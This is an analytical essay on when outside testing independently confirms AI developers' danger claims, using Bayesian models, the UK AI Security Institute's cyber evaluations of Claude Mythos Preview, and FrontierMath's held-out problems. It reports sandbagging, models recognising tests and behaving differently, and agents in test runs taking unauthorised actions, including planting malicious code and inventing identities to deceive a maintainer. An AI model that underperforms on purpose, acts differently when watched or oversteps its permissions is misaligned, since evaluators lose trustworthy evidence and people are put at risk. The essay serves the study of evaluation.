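# How to make outside confirmation of dangerous AI capabilities independent

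## When agreement between a developer and an outsider is evidence

Developers of large AI models test them for capabilities that could cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. A danger claim is a developer's public statement that its model has, or may have, such a capability. Anthropic made one when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing the model's skill at finding security holes. Outside evaluators, such as government institutes, non-profits and paid contractors, may then test the same model. An outsider's finding is corroboration if it agrees with the danger claim and someone offers it as a reason to believe the claim.

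An outsider's agreement with a developer is stronger evidence when the outsider could have reached a different answer. An outsider who reruns the developer's tests with the developer's settings will probably agree whether or not those tests measure anything dangerous, so that agreement may be worth nothing. Agreement counts for more when the outsider uses its own tasks and methods.

### The tests and the motives behind a claim

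The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four kinds of test. Automated question sets are cheap, and language models grade most answers against expert-written rubrics. Agent tests give the model tools and a multi-step task, such as recovering a hidden string of text from a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists probe what the model will do. Uplift trials give people the same task and compare those who have AI help with those who do not. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because they do not mirror real use.

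All four depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Testers will underestimate the model if they try too little, and overestimate it if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score. The institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out the most that a determined user might get from a system.

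A developer can be honest and still wrong, and it also has reasons to overstate or understate the danger. Publicity is the obvious reason to overstate it. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Newport argued that the published numbers for Mythos looked like solid incremental progress, but the press covered the announcement as a catastrophe. Newport said readers should discount almost entirely what AI companies claim until someone independent has checked it. A developer might also hope to influence regulation, since strict rules can burden smaller rivals more than the company that asked for them. Some overstatement is sincere caution, because staff who would rather raise ten false alarms than miss one real danger will say on weak evidence that a model "may" be dangerous.

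Developers also have reasons to understate danger. A finding of danger can delay a launch, oblige the company to pay for safeguards, worry customers and attract regulators or lawsuits. These motives come from a developer's position in the market, and pointing to one does not refute any particular claim. But a motive does change how often the developer would raise the alarm if the model were dangerous, and how often if it were not, and the claim's value as evidence depends on those two rates.

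### The value of one alarm, and of two

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in its odds form:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of it if the model is not. Suppose the developer reports danger with probability 0.9 if its model is dangerous and 0.3 if it is not. The ratio is then 3, so a reader who put the chance of danger at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) before the report should raise it to about 43% (odds of 3 to 4).

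Now an outsider with the same two rates also raises the alarm. The two verdicts are conditionally independent if, for someone who already knows the truth about the model, learning one verdict doesn't help predict the other. In that case the ratios multiply to 9, and the reader's odds become 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%.

A developer's motives affect how often it raises the alarm, and therefore the ratio. A developer that wants attention and raises the alarm over 60% of its harmless models has a ratio of only 1.5. At 90% the ratio is 1 and the claim carries no information, which is roughly how Newport's advice would treat it. A developer with strong reasons to keep quiet might raise the alarm with probability 0.5 if the model is dangerous and 0.05 if not, giving an alarm a ratio of 10. But its silence is only weak evidence that a model is harmless, with a ratio of 0.5/0.95, about 0.53,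 compared with 0.1/0.7, about 0.14, for the original developer. All these rates are illustrative. Estimating real ones would require a long record of danger claims that were later shown to be true or false.

### An outsider who partly copies

Suppose instead that the outsider copies the developer's verdict with probability c and otherwise judges independently, with the rates above. Copying here includes unknowingly using the same faulty test as the developer.

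After the developer has raised the alarm, the outsider also raises it with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.9 if the model is dangerous and c + (1 − c) × 0.3 if it is not. When c = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.65, so the second report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.46, compared with 3 under full independence. When c = 0.8, they are 0.98 and 0.86, and the ratio falls to about 1.14.

| Chance of copying (c) | Ratio of the second alarm | Both alarms together | Belief, starting from 20% | Chance that the outsider contradicts a false alarm |
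|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 69% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 4.4 | 52% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 3.4 | 46% | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 43% | 0% |

The last column gives the reason for the others. An outsider's agreement is stronger evidence the more likely they would have been to disagree if the developer were wrong. Copying from the developer makes that disagreement less likely.

Unlike agreement, disagreement is equally strong evidence at every value of c below 1. An outsider who contradicts the developer cannot have copied the developer's answer, so (1 − c) appears in both probabilities and cancels, leaving a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. A partly dependent evaluator that contradicts the developer therefore deserves as much weight as a fully independent one, though it will contradict the developer less often.

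Adding more outsiders helps less than one might expect. Suppose n evaluators each estimate how capable a model is, their errors have the same spread, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single estimate. Setting this equal to 1/m, the figure for m independent evaluators, gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

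Five evaluators whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. Adding more evaluators with the same correlation never brings the figure to 2, because the equivalent number of independent evaluators, m, approaches 1/ρ as the actual number, n, grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and also found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

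The formula applies to averaged estimates and the copying model to yes-or-no verdicts, but they give similar results. In the copying model, c is exactly the correlation between the two verdicts once the truth is fixed. With c = 0.5, two evaluators are worth 1.33 independent ones under the formula. The copying model gives about 1.35 when evidence is measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with one independent alarm as one unit.

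### Whether independence always helps

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science, more varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly, other things equal. The thesis sounds like common sense, but it has exceptions.

The first came from Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, a source is reliable with probability r, in which case it reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. The rates of 0.9 and 0.3 correspond to r = 0.6 and a = 0.75. Two positive reports then have a combined likelihood ratio of 9 if they come from separate sources and about 3.7 if they come from the same source, so separate sources give much stronger evidence.

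However, two positive results from the same source can be stronger evidence than one from each of two separate sources. Suppose each source has a 0.2 probability of working (r = 0.2) and, if broken, returns a positive result at random with probability 0.2 (a = 0.2). The likelihood ratio is then about 5.1 for two separate sources and 7.25 for the same source used twice. A broken source would probably have returned at least one negative result, so a second positive is good evidence that the source works, and here that outweighs the benefit of independence. In general, separate sources provide stronger confirmation only if (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 0.5.

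Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that broken instruments in science rarely behave like this. His example is the OPERA experiment, which appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Repeating the measurement on the same apparatus would have convinced nobody, because physicists suspected a systematic fault, which would recur. Claveau therefore modelled an unreliable source as one that always gives the same report, whether positive or negative. In his model, a second report from a fully dependent source adds nothing (this is the copying model at c = 1), and two fully independent sources always provide more confirmation than one source consulted twice.

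Claveau again found exceptions for sources that were only partly independent, but only where the reader thinks it at least 82% likely that a source is unreliable. For such a reader, a second alarm can even lower belief, because it suggests that both sources are biased in the same direction. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced these exceptions to inconsistencies in Claveau's measure of partial independence. They disappear with a simpler measure, but the older exceptions remain.

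Distrust is only part of the explanation, however. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier considered a source that is 75% likely to be reliable. It looks for signs that appear only a third of the time when the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time when it is false. One positive report raises belief in the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report from the same source leaves belief at 0.79 if it concerns the same sign, but lowers it to 0.67 if it concerns a different one, because the source is more likely to be one that finds whatever it looks for than two rare signs are to both appear. They concluded that the thesis, which holds that more varied evidence gives stronger support, is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

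Later work has not resolved the problems with the variety of evidence thesis. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* (Osimani and Landes) also finds failures in a model where good sources occasionally err and biased ones, such as sponsored medical studies, lean towards a result without always reporting it. *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities* (Landes and Destercke, 2025) represents a belief as a range of probabilities and finds that the thesis then splits into two separate claims, one about confirming a hypothesis and one about reducing uncertainty.

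The value of repeating an AI evaluation depends on the kind of error. If a model's score varies randomly from run to run, repeat runs by the same team are useful, and Bovens and Hartmann's reasoning applies. If the answer key is wrong or the model has trained on the test questions, every rerun reproduces the fault, as with Claveau's stuck instrument. The worry about copying is mostly about such persistent faults. Claveau and Grenier's case corresponds to a different problem, in which a single evaluator reports success on several tests that even dangerous models usually fail. Using a variety of tests does not remove the need for a second evaluator whose reliability is independent of the first's.

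### Four channels of dependence

A correlation between verdicts does not reveal where it came from. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, separate sources that share evidence, sources that confer with each other and sources that share a background, and point out that all three can produce the same pattern of agreement while behaving differently when circumstances change. In the testing of AI models, dependence can arrive through four channels:

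- *Shared tasks.* The outsider uses the developer's test set, or the developer has already seen the outsider's. If the answers leaked into the training data, both parties see a high score for the same bad reason.
- *Shared access and elicitation.* The developer decides which version of the model the outsider gets, for how long, and with which tools and safeguards. An outsider in a hurry will tend to take over the developer's prompts and settings, along with any mistakes in them.
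- *Shared expectations and analytic freedom.* After a danger claim everyone knows what answer to expect, and testers still have choices to make: which runs to discard, what counts as success, which comparison to put first. Claveau lists, among the causes of systematic bias, researchers who revise a procedure until its output fits what they already believe.
- *Shared money and appointment.* The developer may choose the evaluator, pay it, and decide whether to invite it back. The AI Security Institute attributes the legitimacy of third-party testing to an absence of conflicts of interest, and an evaluator in this position has one.

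Any of these channels can lead to a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several evaluators wrong in the same way. Closing one channel leaves the others open, so secret tasks help little if the developer picks the grader, and a generous independent budget does not help if all the tasks are public. Conferring, in Pilditch and colleagues' sense, can happen through several channels at once, as when a developer shares both its draft findings and its recommended settings.

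Shared tasks are perhaps the easiest channel to overlook. Pilditch and colleagues review experiments in which lay people failed to notice how redundant reports become when sources share evidence, although they were better at allowing for shared backgrounds. Pilditch and colleagues also show that the standard Bayesian tools fail once sources talk to one another across a social network, as evaluators and developers' staff may well do. The copying model is a sketch of the problem, and nobody should expect it to give a value of c for a real evaluator.

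### A model that behaves differently under test

Evaluators can also share an error that comes from the model itself, outside all four channels. If a model can detect tests and performs differently in them, every evaluator may get the same wrong answer, even if their tasks, staff and funding are separate.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models closed questions about which was which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. These scores measure how well models recognize tests when asked, but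 not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on their answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models which say they are in a test behave much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether its aims and conduct are what its makers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

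For danger claims the worrying case is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a capability test. Sandbagging weakens all-clears much more than alarms. In the earlier example, the developer and the independent outsider each had a 0.9 chance of raising the alarm over a dangerous model and a 0.3 chance of raising it over a harmless one. If a dangerous model also has a 20% chance of sandbagging so well that neither party raises the alarm, two alarms still multiply the odds of danger by 7.2, compared with 9 without sandbagging. Two all-clears cut the odds by a factor of only about 2.4, compared with 49. The developer's all-clear alone would have cut them by a factor of 2.5, so the second adds no reassurance. If sandbagging fools every evaluator alike, a third all-clear lowers the factor to about 1.7 and a fourth to 1.2. This happens because each evaluator has a 30% chance of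 raising a false alarm over a harmless model, so a long run of all-clears starts to look like sandbagging.

A finding that a model is dangerous can also be wrong. Li and colleagues note that a model may look more dangerous than it is if it misbehaves because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences, or if it cheats by using its knowledge that the task is a test.

Adding more evaluators of the same kind does not solve this problem, which requires a different kind of measurement. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. That method requires access to the model's internals, which the developer controls if the model is commercial and unreleased.

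## Claude Mythos Preview: what outside tests added to a danger claim

Anthropic made its danger claim about Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, when it announced a programme to secure widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said Mythos Preview had in a few weeks found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

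Anthropic gave three examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

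Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and set a price for participants to pay afterwards.

### Why critics called it publicity

Newport pointed out that Anthropic had made a similar announcement when it released an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company reported then that its security team had used the model to find over 500 zero-days, some decades old. On CyberGym, a public test of hacking skill, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport called this gain incremental, but the failure rate roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

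Other critics examined the findings themselves. Newport cites Philo Groves, who noted that the model's attack on the Firefox browser needed common security features to be off and built on earlier results from Opus. *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, by the journalist Quinn, relays a Tom's Hardware analysis that found Anthropic had extrapolated its "thousands" of serious flaws from fewer than 200 hand-checked reports. Extrapolating is reasonable if the checked reports are a random sample. If 90% of 200 random reports hold up, the true rate is probably within about five points of that. But readers have to trust Anthropic's sampling and its reviewers.

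In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi took Anthropic's word about the danger because the company had shown numerous bugs in public and persuaded the largest technology and security firms to take part, and because a bluff would quickly have backfired. These are stronger reasons to think that Anthropic was not lying than to think that it had measured the danger correctly.

### The UK institute's test

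The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the main outside test, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, about a week after the announcement. It covers two kinds of task. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

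Each challenge tests only one skill, so AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together. It built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

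Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If Mythos and Opus 4.6 were equally good, chance alone would give Mythos all three of the range completions in their 20 combined attempts about one time in ten. The difference in average steps is better evidence of a real gap, because every attempt contributes to it.

Mythos did not complete the second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this does not necessarily show Mythos is weak at industrial attacks, because it got stuck in the IT part of the network and never reached the industrial part.

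The ranges were easier to attack than real networks because they had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that companies often use, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside the network, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and performance was still rising at that limit.

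In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two batches of ten attempts by an unchanged model would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. Completing Cooling Tower for the first time is stronger evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so another developer's model had matched the April result within weeks.

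By then AISI's shorter tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. Mythos solved the six longest of them on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

### Evidence from others who used the model

The project partners ran Mythos on their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The partners knew their own code and could tell whether a flaw was real, but it was Anthropic that published the total. The total also doesn't show how many flaws an older model would have found with the same money and effort.

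Individual flaws are easier to check. Once a maintainer has patched a flaw, anyone can inspect the old code and confirm that the flaw was there, without having to trust Anthropic. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short code computed from the text. Changing the text would change the hash, so when Anthropic releases the details, outsiders can check that it had the same text in April. Neither method shows how much human help the model had or how many false reports it produced.

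Two academic benchmarks tested a later stage of the work, turning a known flaw into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), describes the results. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and must write an attack. A program then checks the attack for 16 separate capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. It repeats some checks with different memory layouts so that an attack that uses a memorised address fails.

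Mythos reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it with the benchmark's standard software, though one reached it on two flaws with its own private software. ExploitBench also partly addresses Groves's objection, because it includes V8's sandbox, a defence that confines an attack to one area of memory.

ExploitGym, by researchers at four universities and institutes, has 898 patched flaws from a wider range of software. With two hours per task and the optional security defences turned off, Mythos succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

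Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks and sent the ExploitBench transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results. That protects against misreported scores, but it would not show whether more effort went into getting good results from Mythos than from other developers' models. The flaws were also public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Lee gave one example that counts against this. Mythos carried out an attack using a method that he had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex, and he knew of no public description of it.

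### Reproducing the findings with smaller models

The security company AISLE tried to reproduce some of Anthropic's findings without Mythos. It showed eight other models the code containing a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. The investor Tunguz reports in *The Jagged Frontier of AI Security* that all eight found the flaw, including one with 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. According to Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*, AISLE concluded that the advantage lies more in the system built around a model than in the model itself. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

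AISLE's experiment set the models an easier task than the one Anthropic had described. A reader who replied to Newport quoted AISLE's caveat that it had given the models the vulnerable function directly, often with hints about what to look for. AISLE argued in the same report that good software around a model will narrow the search in the same way. The reader objected that AISLE had not demonstrated this step, which is the hardest one.

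Searching a whole program is hard largely because of false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them is exploitable. A model that always recognises the flaw, but also flags 5% of the sound functions, will produce about 500 false alarms for one real finding. AISLE ran a false-positive test on 25 models, in which small open models did better than most of the leading developers' models, including every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5. That result supports AISLE's argument, but the test did not require models to search a full codebase.

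AISLE's result therefore shows that a model need not be like Mythos to recognise this flaw when shown it. It could not refute the claims that Mythos finds such flaws on its own and turns them into working attacks.

Some of the sceptics' evidence may also not have been independent. Newport listed a report by the head of the AI company Hugging Face and an experiment by the researcher Stanislav Fort as separate findings. According to the same reader, both came from AISLE's experiment. If so, Newport counted one piece of evidence twice.

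### Where the outsiders depended on Anthropic

The outside evidence varied in how much of the work Anthropic controlled:

| Evidence | Who chose the tasks | Who ran the model | Who published the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's ranges and challenges | AISI | AISI | AISI |
| ExploitBench | Academic authors | Anthropic, for its own models | The authors and Anthropic |
| ExploitGym | Academic authors, with contributions from AI companies | Anthropic, for Opus 4.6 and Mythos | The authors and Anthropic |
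| Partners' bug searches | The partners | The partners | Anthropic, as a total |
| AISLE's experiment | AISLE, from Anthropic's published findings | AISLE, on other models | AISLE |

AISI's test was the most independent of those that used Mythos, but it was still open to some of the four channels of dependence. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had any say over publication. The first channel is shared tasks. AISI used its own tasks, but Anthropic could have learned about the ranges from a research paper in which AISI described them, although a description is much less useful than the network itself. AISI did not report whether Anthropic had seen the tasks or their solutions. This matters most for the May result, in which a later version of the model completed a range that the earlier one had failed. General improvement is the simplest explanation, but a reader cannot rule out that Anthropic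 had learned something from the first round.

Anthropic supplied the model and therefore decided which version AISI tested, while AISI set the computing budget. The institute works under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI did not publish the terms of access with its Mythos results, but an account Anthropic gave in September 2025 offers some idea of the usual arrangement. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information.

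AISI published after Anthropic's claim was widely known, so expectations about the results were hard to avoid. It had already given earlier models the same tests, which limited its freedom to adjust the comparison. But its report sets no score at which Anthropic's claim would have failed. Anthropic's safety policy didn't set a threshold either, so outsiders could measure how capable Mythos was but had no agreed score to compare it with. Zvi observed that cyber risk was not a major category in the policy, and that Anthropic withheld the model even though it had judged catastrophic risks to be low under the policy.

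As for money, AISI has government funding, while the partners were using credits from Anthropic.

Besides the four channels, a developer can influence an outside test by controlling what the evaluator may publish. AISI published its results on its own website but did not say whether Anthropic could review or delay them. AISI's later conduct suggests it could publish embarrassing findings. In August it reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. Ticong reports that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards.

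### Which claims the tests confirmed

AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at multi-step attacks on undefended networks. This counts as corroboration because the institute could easily have found otherwise. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps on the same range, and nothing in the test's design prevented Mythos from averaging 16 as well. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym results suggest that Mythos was also better at writing attacks, though Anthropic ran its own models in those tests.

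The tests did not confirm that Mythos was a danger to well-defended systems, and they could not have refuted it. Suppose a model that can break into well-defended companies has a 0.95 chance of completing The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts, and a model that can only break into undefended ones has a 0.8 chance. Completing the range then favours the more dangerous model by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, whereas failing all ten attempts would have favoured the less dangerous one by a ratio of 4. These rates are invented, but a pass is weak evidence on any test that both kinds of model usually pass. AISI has said it plans to build ranges with active defences.

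Anthropic's comparison with skilled humans also remained mostly untested. AISI estimated how long a person would need to complete its range, but did not report a direct test of Mythos against human experts on it.

Some readers treated the results as more certain than AISI did. On 15 April, British ministers cited AISI's test in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) and told companies that the threat they faced was changing. Help Net Security was too certain about the model's limits. Its article *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* stated that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although AISI had not tested any hardened networks.

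### The withheld test of Mythos 5.1

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, before their release. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and the Financial Times reported the following week that the company had declined to submit it to AISI for pre-release testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that similar American organisations did get access, and that this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

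Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times. It had said a week earlier that it was working with the US government to widen access in the United States and abroad, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the story by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika. A British government source said that security officials feared the refusal was the start of a trend, and that some suspected the US had requested it. The Cabinet Office said publicly that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI later wrote, in a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

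The US government was already involved in deciding who could use such models. In June it temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that the companies' lists of trusted partners now needed government approval, although the White House called participation voluntary. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior US official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model.

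LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. LBC also states that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the American request. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* notes that Anthropic reportedly gave AISI no explanation. Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether the others include Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

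A developer or government that can withhold a model from outside testers can also prevent an unwelcome finding. If evaluators test only the models that someone chooses to submit, their results will tend to agree with developers' claims too often, even if the evaluators are scrupulous. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because it expected AISI to contradict its claims, and American policy is the more likely explanation.

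AISI and Anthropic have continued to disagree in public. In late October, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that both had found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested.

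## FrontierMath: a test set partly hidden from the company that paid for it

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, provides the best public record of a held-out task set in use, meaning test tasks, or their solutions, that the developer of the tested model has not seen. A high score on it is not evidence of danger, but holding tasks out is the obvious way to keep shared tasks from making an outside test less independent. FrontierMath's makers have published how many problems the developer could see and how its models scored on each part, which AISI has not done for its Mythos test.

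The research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of new, unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Most would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each answer is a number or other mathematical object that a program can check, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Epoch later sorted 300 problems into Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and added 50 research-level problems as Tier 4.

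### Who owned the problems

OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI has all the problem statements and all the solutions except those to a holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI can therefore stop a third party from checking the test itself.

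OpenAI's funding became public only on 20 December, when a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged the company's support. The same day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. In November the best models had solved less than 2% of the problems. In January an Epoch contractor complained in a post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments. He said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funder, or its access to the problems, until about the time of the o3 launch. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that OpenAI had not yet said whether it used the problems to train o3, despite being asked.

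Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. One reader told him to get it in writing. A mathematician who had contributed problems replied that a written promise wouldn't reassure him much, because he didn't know how anyone would check it. He added that people often train on test data without noticing. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring many experimental models and keeping the designs that do best.

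Epoch could not yet use the holdout set to check OpenAI's score because the set was not finished. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote in January that he thought the score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

When o3 came out in April 2025, independent tests put the public version at about 10%, according to a post carried by Lightnews. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons other than leaked problems why its results differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing power, and it scored its models on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. A held-out set does not correct for differences in software or computing power, which affect elicitation rather than the choice of tasks.

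### How much was hidden

"Held out" means different things in different parts of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237, so Epoch holds out only the other 53 solutions. Of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, OpenAI has both the statements and solutions for 28 and neither for the other 20.

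Withholding only the solutions gives weaker protection, because a company that has the problems can hire a mathematician to solve them or train on its own model's best attempts.

Testing a model requires showing it the questions, so even the 20 fully withheld problems passed through OpenAI's servers when Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. There is no evidence that OpenAI kept or used them. Epoch took more care with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, running it on another firm's servers "for data security".

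Published work can also contain a shortcut to a secret problem. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

### Scores on the two parts

OpenAI's models did worse on the Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, although they should have done better on them if they had memorised the solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, five of them from the held-out 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 it could not, and concludes that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro also did worse on Tier 4 where OpenAI had the solutions, but it did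 better where OpenAI had them on Tiers 1–3.

| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 22% |

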